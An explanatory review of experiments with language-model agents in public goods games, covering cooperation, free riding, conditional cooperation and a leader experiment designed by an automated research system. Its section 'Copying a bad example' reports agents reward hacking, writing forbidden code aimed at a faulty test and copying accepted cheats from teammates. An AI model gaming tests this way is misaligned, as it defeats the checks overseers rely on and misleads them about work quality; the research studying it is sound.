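Results varied widely even for a single model. When Seyedin and colleagues reran what seems to be the same condition in another part of their study, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed something in only 55.5% of its decisions, down from 96%. They ran each condition only five times. Communication also made a large difference. When agents could post messages to the whole group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed all 20 tokens on average.

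The wording of the prompt can matter as much. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated three human experiments with GPT-4o-mini agents. In one of the original experiments, people gave 60% of their money when the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and 40% when the same game was called the "Taxation Game". The agents gave more than 60% in the first and less than 40% in the second, so the name affected them in the same direction but more strongly.

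In a five-round version, the "Teamwork" agents started at 75% and ended at 55%, while the "Taxation" agents started at 30% and ended at 45%. Sreedhar and colleagues had expected the effect of the name to fade, as similar effects do among people in a pricing game. But each group contained two agents of each kind, so the two kinds may have converged because they were reacting to the same results.

Sreedhar and colleagues also compared private and visible contributions. The agents gave about 35% of their money when they contributed in private and 60% when the others could hear the amount. In a review of 71 experiments on people, the difference was only 6 percentage points. But the agents took turns, so in the visible version the later ones could apparently hear what the earlier ones gave before deciding. Some of the increase may therefore have come from agents following earlier contributions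 rather than from being watched.

The third experiment varied how much money the players had. The table shows the share that agents gave in groups of three, with either equal endowments or one player at each endowment level.

| Endowment | Everyone has the same | One player each with $20, $50 and $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

Only the drop among the richest agents was statistically significant. In the human experiment, too, only the richest players gave less in unequal groups. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that agents can show the direction of an effect but often exaggerate its size. However, each comparison used only 10 to 25 games, and all used the same model.

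The language of the prompt can change how much agents cooperate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play in English or Vietnamese. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Each agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages but fell faster in Vietnamese. When the prompt described an agent as cooperative, GPT-4o cooperated far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both. In both languages, agents cooperated more when the multiplier was higher, as people usually do.

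### Reasoning models and free riding

Companies train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. One might expect these models to free-ride more, since a selfish player who thinks the game through should give nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this between January and March 2025 with seven agents per game. In each of 15 rounds, each agent chose one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6. Members of one group also received 20 extra tokens that they could spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gave another member one token or took away three. In the table, a free rider is anyone who gave 5 tokens or fewer, a looser definition than usual. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and co-authors.

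| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
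| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

All five reasoning setups (the last five rows) gave less than the four ordinary models. The ordinary models became more cooperative over the rounds, while o1-mini's contributions fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount whatever happened. In their written explanations, agents in groups that became more cooperative mostly appealed to the group's benefit, while agents in groups that became less cooperative more often cited self-interest or free riding.

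o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less giving. The high-effort figure comes from a single run, though, so the rise may be chance. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while two of the four ordinary models came from other companies, so differences between the two groups may reflect the company rather than reasoning. Affonso's finding that the company matters more than reasoning ability supports this concern.

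Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, provide a closer comparison because both models came from OpenAI. They put GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 in groups of four, in every possible combination. Groups with o1, even mixed groups, cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. This is some evidence that one agent's selfish play can affect the others, as a free rider's does in a human group.

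Every model in the table rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. In this game a reward moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens in total, so agents that reward each other waste fewer tokens. But punishment may do more to discourage free riding. Llama 3.3 70B contributed as much as people did, though it punished only about once for every 17 rewards.

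In Teo's June 2026 experiments with Qwen 2.5, a family of models released in 2024, the option to punish lowered agents' contributions in the last round by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens, depending on the model's size. Teo notes that among people, it raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. At three of the six sizes, agents tended to punish those who had given more. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect.

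### Whether contributions decline

Teo mainly wanted to find out which settings make agents play like people. All the models came from one family, so differences between them were unlikely to reflect different companies' training methods. Teo used six model sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), five temperatures, and prompts that were neutral, cooperative or competitive. Half of the runs used base models, which have only learned to continue text, and half used versions trained further to follow instructions. Teo also stored the models' parameters at two levels of precision. These settings give 360 combinations.

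For each combination, 24 groups of four agents played ten rounds with 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.4. Teo compared the agents, round by round, with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen.

| | Average change per round, in tokens | Distance from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.91 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | +0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 billion | +0.13 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | +0.19 | 0.45 |
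| 7 billion | +0.13 | 0.52 |
| 14 billion | +0.16 | 0.43 |
| 32 billion | +0.15 | 0.40 |

At these rates, people's contributions fall by about 8 tokens over the ten rounds, while those of the largest model rise by about 1. The last column gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, across all contribution amounts, between the share of agents and the share of people who gave that amount or less. A distance of 0.40 means that the two shares differ by 40 percentage points at the amount where they differ most.

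None of the 360 combinations reproduced the decline in contributions seen in people. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens a round.

Of the settings tested, instruction training raised first-round contributions the most, perhaps because it makes models more inclined to be helpful. Larger models settled at lower contributions in later rounds. Higher temperatures spread first-round choices more widely around one typical answer, but did not produce the distinct types found in human groups, such as free riders and conditional cooperators. Numerical precision made no measurable difference.

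Cooperative or competitive wording had no overall effect, whereas the name of the game did in Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment. But competitive wording raised first-round contributions in smaller models and lowered them in larger ones, which suggests that only the larger models responded to its meaning.

Teo then tested whether agents anticipate the end of the game. People tend to give less when they know a round is the last. When the prompt stated that it was the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model gave its usual amount at every temperature but one. But it gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another than when the game had a fixed length. Teo concludes that the agents recall a response suited to a type of game and do not work out what to do in each round.

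Not all language models keep their contributions flat across rounds. Teo notes that the newer and larger models in Affonso's study stopped cooperating in the last round. Contributions also fell over ten rounds in the three-player game that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in 2025, although some of those agents had instructions to be selfish.

A fall in agents' average cooperation would not be enough to show that they decide as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents with people at several levels in a network game.

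### A fixed share in a collective-risk game

In October 2026, Huynh and colleagues published a study of five newer models in a game where the value of contributing varies a lot. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out all of it with a probability the players know.

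An equal share of the target is 20 units, which leaves each player with 20. If nobody contributes, players keep an average of 36 units when the risk is 10% and 4 units when it is 90%. The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50% and reach the target when it is higher. At zero risk, a contribution is wasted because the pool returns nothing.

The table shows how much each agent gave over the whole game when it played with copies of itself. In the last three columns, the prompt used more neutral wording and stated that only the agent's own final payoff mattered.

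| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

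When they weren't given a goal, four of the five models gave about an equal share at every positive risk level. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four models also contributed when there was no risk, which caution can't explain, though it might explain paying 20 units to avoid a small risk. Neutral wording alone barely changed the models' contributions. Stating the goal stopped most of the wasted contributions, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

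Language-model agents often answered direct questions about the game better than they played it. In separate prompts, Huynh and colleagues asked whether paying an equal share or giving nothing would earn more. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite usually picked the right option for each risk level, but in the game they contributed nearly the same amount at every level. An agent's correct explanation of a game is therefore poor evidence that it will play accordingly.

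Qwen3-235B showed the last-round drop that Teo didn't find in the older Qwen models. Almost all its agents gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in only 2% of games. The agents stopped giving just as often when their contribution was needed as when it wasn't, so they probably weren't calculating that they could free-ride. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it.

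### Whether agents are conditional cooperators

Teo also used a simple form of the strategy method. The prompt described the usual game and added a sentence such as "Suppose the other 3 participants each place 12 tokens". Teo varied the number from 0 to 20 in steps of 2 and collected 20 answers for each value. The table shows how many extra tokens an agent gave for each extra token in the others' average.

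| Qwen 2.5 model | Temperature 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 7 billion | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 32 billion | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Larger models have steeper slopes at every temperature. The largest model roughly matches the range of 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for human conditional cooperators, but the human figure varies between experiments. Fischbacher and Gächter's average table, which includes free riders, has a slope of 0.425, while Cartwright and Lovett's conditional cooperators had a slope of 0.80 when they responded to a group average. The slopes for the 7-billion-parameter model are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.17, so that model may hardly respond to others' contributions.

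Teo's prompt described ten rounds with the same partners, while the human version covers a game played once. An agent's answer could therefore be strategic, though agents that ignore the final round are probably not planning far ahead.

In Teo's results, the largest model matches others only partly, yet its contributions don't fall as people's do when they match partly. Teo argues that this is because agents don't update their expectations during the game. But a rule with a slope below 1 does not always lead to a decline. Suppose each agent gives 4 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the previous round. If everyone starts at 8 tokens, everyone stays at 8. Under Fischbacher and Gächter's average rule (0.956 plus 0.425 times the others' average), contributions would settle at 1.7 tokens. The agents may give more than people do when others give nothing, which the slope does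 not measure. In Teo's neutral games, the instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model still gave 8.0 tokens in the last round, which would fit such a rule.

In their collective-risk study, Huynh and colleagues tested how an agent responds to others by grouping it with five scripted partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 7.8 units in total when its partners always gave nothing and 15.3 when they always gave the maximum. Two other models gave less when their partners were generous. GPT-5.6 Luna's total fell from 8.5 to 4.5, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 29.9 to 20.4. Giving less to generous partners makes sense in this game, because they can reach the target without the agent's help. Most of the agents responded to what others did, but the results don't show that they matched it. For Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, much of the giving came after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it.

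### Agents that always give

A few generous members might influence a group of agents the way a leader influences a group of people. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, tested this in February 2026 with 108 sessions of ten agents. In each session, none, one or two of the ten were simple programs that contributed everything they had in every round. The other agents used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They started with 10 tokens and carried their earnings over from round to round, and the MPCR was 0.3.

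All ten agents contributed at the same time, so this was not a leader game. The language-model agents learned about the generous players only from the results of earlier rounds. In half of the sessions they saw what each player had given, and in the other half they saw only the group's average. Hu and colleagues excluded the programs from their analysis of contributions, so any increase came from the language models.

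Without generous players, contributions in the baseline condition began at around 55% of agents' wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points a round. One generous player almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1.2 points a round. Showing every player's contribution stopped the decline even without a generous player. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to increase its contributions most over the rounds.

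To find out why, Hu and colleagues asked agents in each round what share they expected the others to give. They then divided each contribution into three parts:

contribution = what the others actually gave + error in the agent's expectation + difference between the agent's contribution and its expectation

The second part is what an agent expects the others to give minus what they actually give, and the third is what the agent gives minus what it expects from the others. If the others give 60% and an agent expects 55% but gives 50%, both parts are −5 points. With two generous players in the group, the second part was 5.0 points lower than without them and the third was 4.1 points lower, so the agents underestimated the others more and gave less relative to what they expected. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents partly took advantage of the generous players, and gave more only because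 the group around them was giving more.

An agent could show the same pattern without changing how it decides what to give. Suppose that ordinary agents each give 50%. Replacing two of an agent's nine partners with players who give everything raises the partners' average from 50% to 61%. An agent that correctly predicts this average and always gives 80% of it would then give 49% instead of 40%. The gap between its expectation and its contribution would grow from 10 to 12 percentage points, although the agent had not become more selfish. The behavior that Hu and colleagues call free riding may therefore be partial matching, which is also common in people.

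They also tested whether the generous players had changed the agents' dispositions or only made them comply for a while. After ten rounds, each agent played a single-round game with "9 new strangers". It kept its last summary of its beliefs but not the history of contributions. If the agents had adopted a norm of giving, those from groups with generous players should have given more than the rest.

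Agents generally did not keep giving more when they started a new game. Contributions depended mainly on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave much more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The exception was GPT-4.1 agents from groups that had two generous players and made every contribution visible, which kept giving roughly 2 tokens more in the new game.

Hu and colleagues interpret the result as compliance without a change in values. The result is good evidence that the effect didn't last, but the test was quite hard to pass. Agents could carry over from the first ten rounds only what was in the short summary. A human conditional cooperator might also give less to strangers, having no reason to expect the same generosity from them. The experiment had no human group, so it is unclear whether people would have behaved differently.

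### The influence of the majority

Seyedin and colleagues studied the opposite case, where a selfish agent joins a cooperative group. Qwen Plus never contributed when it played with copies of itself without communicating. In mixed groups with an elected manager who could reward and punish, it always contributed, giving an average of 19.0 of its 20 tokens.

The manager was not essential, since cooperation was 99.5% over all 20 rounds with four Claude agents and no manager. But the agents in these groups could talk to each other, and communication alone had raised Qwen Plus's cooperation from 0% to 62% when it played with copies of itself. Its partners' example could therefore explain only the rise above 62%.

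The majority's influence also had limits. In groups that contained both Qwen Plus and Grok 3 but no manager, both models drifted towards giving nothing by the last round. A single selfish agent in a group of five seems to adapt to the others, but two can stay selfish. The evidence comes from a small number of model combinations, and the percentages count giving even one token as cooperation.

### Taking turns on a shared task

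Agents that work together often act in sequence, each seeing what came before. In *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) model such teamwork as a sequential public goods game, using a method they call MAC-SPGG. Three small models answer a question one after another, and the last answer counts as the group's. An agent's contribution is the quality of its answer, and the computing effort it uses counts against its payoff.

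In the ordinary game, each agent would do best to make as little effort as possible. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the reward:

reward = −cost + (ρ / n) × C − penalty if C is below B + γ × (cᵢ / B) × C

C is the score of the final answer, B is the score needed for success, n is the number of agents and cᵢ is the agent's own score. The number ρ sets how much of the group's result each agent receives. The last term, whose size depends on γ, rewards each agent for its own quality, and the reward is larger when the group does well. Liang and colleagues prove that if γ, ρ and the penalty are large enough, making an effort is the only equilibrium. They then use the reward to train a controller that adjusts how each model answers.

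Teams in which every agent saw all the earlier answers got 77% of school mathematics problems right without the method and 96% with it. On a general knowledge test, they got 71% without it and 72% with it. The best single model, Qwen3-8B, got 92% of the mathematics problems right when its prompt included worked examples, so the gain from using a team was fairly small.

Accuracy depended heavily on which model went last, whereas a leader influences others by going first. Teams got 90% to 96% of the mathematics problems right when one of the two larger models went last, and only 61% to 72% when the smallest did. A good early answer was of limited use if a weak model answered last. The method shows that designers can make contributing worthwhile for agents that move in sequence, but not that agents follow a good example when they would earn more by ignoring it.

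### Copying a bad example

The strongest evidence that agents follow one another comes from experiments on cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed.

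In one experiment, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, one example was often enough to lead agents to cheat, as the table shows.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
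| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The agents might have copied a cheat because the record implied that cheating was allowed, or because it showed them a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. This suggests that permission mattered, but 68% is still very high. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. Players in a public goods game already know how to give any amount, so they have no real method to learn from others. Copying there would have to come from permission, a norm or expectations about others, so it might well be weaker.

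In two experiments, it made little difference who set the example. An anonymous piece of cheating code raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and attributing the code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In the other experiment, agents copied a cheat slightly more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84). The leader experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues tests this more directly because it varies whether the leader chose the contribution.

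Vaid also tested whether the habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the 70% figure fell to 39%. This may help explain why Hu and colleagues found so little lasting generosity, since their agents also kept only a summary. How long an example affects agents seems to depend heavily on how much of it remains in the prompt.

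In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels showing what had been accepted. With one planted cheat, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, but still rose to 30% when honest agents stayed silent.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never followed the example. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Other models from the same company may behave differently. Vaid cites an experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

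## One leader experiment run on agents and on people

Leaders who decide how much to give often react to what their followers have done, which makes it hard to tell who influences whom. In an experiment published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by fixing the leader's contribution at 2, 5 or 8 tokens out of 10 and comparing how followers responded. Some followers learned that the leader chose the amount, and others learned that the leader had no choice. An AI system called S-Researcher designed the experiment, which ran first on language-model agents and then on 120 people.

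### How the system works

S-Researcher divides a social scientist's work among several language-model agents. A user enters a research question and a short description of the situation, and one agent recommends one of three approaches: looking for patterns in a simulation, testing rival hypotheses, or varying possible causes to explain something already observed. The public goods study took the third approach, which philosophers call abduction.

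Three more agents design the experiment. The first describes the players, the rules and the order of events in a standard format for simulations. The second chooses the conditions, the number of repetitions and the statistical tests. The third writes the changes between conditions. Simulation software called YuLan-OneSim then maps which action triggers which, turns the map into program code and runs it. Other agents analyse the data, draw charts and write a report, which they revise until it passes an automated quality check.

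Researchers can step in at any stage, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they changed anything in this study. The question they gave the system also already asked how the leader's amount and the perceived intention behind it affect followers, so an experiment that varies these two things follows almost directly. Economists had known for decades that leaders influence followers, so S-Researcher's main contribution was to turn the question into specific conditions.

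The code may also contain mistakes. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the software on 50 scenarios. The software needed about six minutes for each and produced around 570 lines of code. The code scored 4.2 out of 5 on average, and 4.0 for economic scenarios, where a 4 means the code runs smoothly but needs small manual corrections. Most of the errors were logical, such as giving a variable the wrong value. Such an error can change the results without stopping the program, so it would be useful to know whether anyone checked the code for the public goods game.

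### The six conditions

The game is the same as in the first worked example, with four players, 10 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. The leader contributes one of three amounts, either voluntarily or not, which gives six conditions. Each condition had 100 follower agents, and running all six three times produced 1,800 decisions. Before deciding, each follower saw the leader's contribution and whether it was voluntary.

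A hundred followers can't form complete groups of one leader and three followers, so the agents may have answered separately. This would matter little in a single round, because followers decide at the same time and only need to know what the leader did.

Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of the same design with people. They don't report each condition's average contribution as a number, but they do give the results of a regression on the leader's amount and on whether the gift was imposed:

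| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient (β) for the leader's amount | 0.794 | 0.491 |
| Coefficient (β) for an imposed gift | 0.104 | 0.251 |

All four coefficients are statistically significant. Agents and people both gave more when the leader gave more, and more after an imposed gift than after a chosen gift of the same size. The six condition means for agents and people had a correlation of 0.915, but two sets of means that mostly rise with the leader's amount would correlate strongly in any case.

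The effect of imposing the gift is the more surprising result, because people in Falk and colleagues' two-player experiment responded more to chosen gifts than to imposed ones.

### What the coefficients mean

Wang and colleagues do not state the units of the coefficients. If the units are tokens, people gave 0.49 tokens more for each extra token from the leader, and 0.25 more if the gift was imposed, while agents gave 0.79 more. A leader breaks even in this game at 0.5, which is well below the figure for agents and just above the 0.49 for people.

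The coefficients may instead be standardised, measuring changes in standard deviations rather than tokens. This seems more likely, partly because the same publication uses standardised coefficients in a study of teachers' attention. The token reading also fits poorly with how people usually behave. Among 120 people, a difference of 0.25 tokens would be statistically significant only if contributions within a condition had a standard deviation below about 0.7 tokens, or 1.2 if each person's three rounds counted as independent. Human followers usually differ more than that, since some give nothing and others match the leader.

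If the coefficients are standardised, they can't show whether leading pays, and they make agents and people hard to compare. Suppose that agents and people both add half a token for each extra token from the leader, but that contributions within a condition have a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens among people and 0.5 among agents. The standardised coefficient would be 0.44 for people and 0.93 for agents, even though both respond equally in tokens. The agents' higher coefficient for the leader's amount may therefore reflect less variation among agents rather than a stronger response to the leader.

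The relative importance of the two causes is easier to compare. The table shows how many extra tokens a leader would have to give to raise contributions as much as imposing the gift did. The standardised version assumes equal numbers in each condition.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| If the coefficients are in tokens | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| If the coefficients are standardised | 0.64 | 2.5 |

In both cases, relative to the gift's size, how it came about affected people about four times as much as agents. This supports the conclusion that the agents responded too little to whether the leader had a choice. But if the coefficients are standardised, imposing a gift had the same effect on people as 2.5 extra tokens from the leader, which is not a small effect in a game with 10 tokens.

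### Nearly identical agents

The agents' responses were 20 to 300 times less variable than people's. Wang and colleagues don't define this measure, but they probably compared variances, which are squared standard deviations. If people's contributions had a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens, one 300 times smaller would be about 0.008. A group of 100 agents giving whole tokens can't have a standard deviation that small unless they all give the same amount, because a single agent differing by one token raises it to about 0.1.

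The numbers make sense if they compare variances. If the agents' variance were 300 times smaller than people's, about 98 of 100 agents would have given the same amount and the other two a token more or less. If it were 20 times smaller, the agents' standard deviation would be about 0.6 tokens.

A hundred such agents are closer to one participant who answers a hundred times than to a hundred participants. Running more of them makes the estimate of the model's average more precise but adds little information about how people differ. Because the agents are so similar, even very small effects become statistically significant, which may be why Wang and colleagues describe the effect of imposing the gift on agents as significant in one place and "near-zero" in another.

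### Does a small chosen gift look selfish?

Wang and colleagues suggest that followers blame a leader who chooses to give little, but not one who had no choice. Followers would then give less after a small voluntary contribution than after a small imposed one.

If this is right, imposing the gift should matter most when the leader gives 2 tokens, and matter less or even have the opposite effect at 8. The table shows how much more followers would give after an imposed gift than after a chosen one. Its figures come from the simplified model of intentions, with the same invented numbers as before but with a stricter standard of fairness added.

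| Amount that followers think is fair | Leader gives 2 | Leader gives 5 | Leader gives 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | +0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 10 tokens | +2.4 | +1.5 | +0.6 |

Even followers who think a leader should give everything would react four times as strongly at 2 tokens as at 8. Changing the fair amount raises or lowers all three numbers in each row together, so the advantage of imposed gifts doesn't grow with their size under any standard of fairness.

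Among people, however, the advantage did grow. Followers gave more after imposed gifts, and the gap was wider at 5 and 8 tokens than at 2. The selfishness explanation predicts the opposite pattern.

Part of the reason may be that followers give little after a gift of 2 tokens anyway. If they give about 1 token after an imposed gift, they can't give more than 1 token less after a chosen one. This limit could hide some resentment after a small gift, but it doesn't explain why people gave more after an imposed gift of 8.

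The widening may also be due to chance. If people were divided evenly, each condition would have at most 20 participants. If each made one decision and contributions had a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens, the difference between the gaps at 2 and 8 tokens would have a standard error of about 1.1 tokens. The gap would then have to widen by more than 2 tokens to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Averaging over three rounds would lower the standard error somewhat, but Wang and colleagues report neither the size of the widening nor a test of it. The human results therefore count against their explanation but don't rule it out.

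Sympathy is one explanation that fits the widening better. Followers may want to make up for a loss that the leader did not choose, and that loss is four times as large when the leader has to give 8 tokens as when the leader has to give 2. If the followers give nothing, a leader who has to give 2 tokens ends up with 8.8 and each follower with 10.8, while a leader who has to give 8 ends up with 5.2 and each follower with 13.2. Followers may feel less obliged to a volunteer, who accepted the loss knowingly.

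Suspicion could have a similar effect. Followers might see a large voluntary gift as an attempt to get them to contribute, but they could not suspect this of a leader who had no choice. Followers who resent being manipulated would then give less after a chosen gift than after a forced one, especially if the gift was large.

Followers might also take an assigned amount as a hint about what the experimenter expects. This would explain why they contribute more after an imposed gift of 8 than after a chosen one, but an imposed gift of 2 should then lower contributions. The explanation fits the results for low gifts only if followers would otherwise have given less than 2.

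An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by asking followers how selfish, unlucky or calculating the leader seemed, but Wang and colleagues don't report asking this. Even if people and agents both give more after imposed gifts, they may do so for different reasons.

### What the design cannot show

Every condition had a leader, so the experiment measures how followers respond to the amount the leader gives but not what a group gains from having a leader. Suppose followers give 2 tokens when the leader gives 2, 3.5 when the leader gives 5, and 5 when the leader gives 8. If players would also give 2 without a leader, leaders who give 5 or 8 raise contributions. If players would give 5 without a leader, a leader who gives 8 doesn't change followers' contributions, and leaders who give 2 or 5 lower them. The results from the six conditions would be the same in either case.

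This possibility is realistic, since Gächter and Renner's leaders influenced their followers without raising contributions overall.

The three amounts also leave out leaders who give nothing or everything. A leader who chooses to keep all 10 tokens might provoke much more blame than one who gives 2. The selfishness explanation would be most likely to hold in that case, and it would be useful to compare such a leader with one who was not allowed to give.

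Wang and colleagues describe the response to the leader's amount as "behavioral anchoring", but the results are equally compatible with a dislike of unequal earnings, because a larger gift leaves the leader's earnings further behind the followers'. A larger gift may also change what followers expect of one another, at least when the leader chose it. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter could show followers a random number that has no effect on anyone's earnings.

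### Missing details

Without a supplement to the April 2026 publication, several important details remain unknown, including which language model played the followers. The software doesn't identify the model, because users set it in a configuration file, according to documentation by RUC-GSAI, the school at Renmin University of China where the team works. In their 2025 tests, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write code and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run a simulation with 100,000 agents, but neither choice shows which model they used in the public goods study.

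The choice of model matters because Teo found that matching slopes vary widely even within a single model family. The YuLan-OneSim software can retrain a model on feedback about its earlier answers, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they used this feature for the public goods game. They also don't give the prompts or the temperature. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the simulation exactly or check whether slightly different wording would remove the small effect of imposing the gift.

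It is also unclear how the voluntary gifts came about. A leader free to choose could give any amount from 0 to 10, but every gift in the experiment was 2, 5 or 8. The experimenters may have let real leaders choose only from these three amounts, used only the groups whose leaders happened to choose them, or written the gifts in advance and told followers that a leader had chosen them.

The last method is harmless with language-model agents, whose leader exists only as text, but with people it could distort the main result. Participants who doubt that a real person chose to give 8 tokens may feel little obligation to respond. They might believe an openly imposed gift more readily, because they don't have to believe that a stranger was generous. Followers would then give more after imposed gifts than after chosen ones even if they didn't care about intentions, and the gap could well be largest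 for the most generous gifts.

How the imposed gifts are chosen also matters. Followers may attribute an amount drawn at random, as with Falk and colleagues' dice, to the leader's bad luck, but they may take an amount set by the experimenter as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues don't describe how they recruited the 120 people or whether payment depended on the game's outcome. If contributions were hypothetical, giving cost participants nothing, and the results are harder to compare with those of ordinary public goods games. They also don't mention testing whether participants understood the payoffs. Confused participants may treat the leader's contribution as advice about how much to give, so misunderstanding could explain some of their response to the amount the leader gave.

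The number of human followers is also uncertain. All 120 people could have been followers, 20 in each condition, if the experimenters wrote the leaders' moves, but there were only 90, or 15 in each condition, if every group of four had a human leader. It is also unclear whether people stayed in the same group for all three rounds and saw the results after each. If they did, some contributions may have been strategic, and contributions within a group would not be independent.

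### What the expert reviewers thought

Three experts with research experience in the social sciences and humanities independently scored the automated report on the public goods game from 1 to 5 on 12 criteria, giving it an average of 3.82. S-Researcher's report on a simulation of how culture spreads averaged 3.89, and its report on the study of teachers' attention averaged 3.47. Each report had its own three reviewers.

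The difference between 3.89 and 3.82 is too small to mean much. With three reviewers and 12 criteria, it amounts to two or three points across 36 scores. An earlier evaluation by Wang and colleagues gave eight automated reports an average of 3.31, but it used GPT-4o as the judge and covered different topics, so we can't tell whether the system has improved.

Across all three studies, the experts liked the clear questions, logical structure and choice of statistical methods. They gave high scores for relevance and the feasibility of the design, and lower ones for accuracy and insight. Their most common criticisms were that the reports made too little use of existing research, discussed theory only superficially and lacked robustness checks. Some also thought the reports did not turn key concepts into measurable variables well enough.

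Wang and colleagues combine the comments on the three reports, so it is unclear which criticisms concerned the public goods game, but several apply to it. The experiment was supposed to study perceived intentions, but it varied only whether the leader had a choice and did not measure what followers perceived. A closer reading of earlier work on fairness would also have suggested checking the human results for an effect of choice that depended on the size of the gift. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the simulations with different language models as a robustness check.

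## Measuring agreement between simulated and human results

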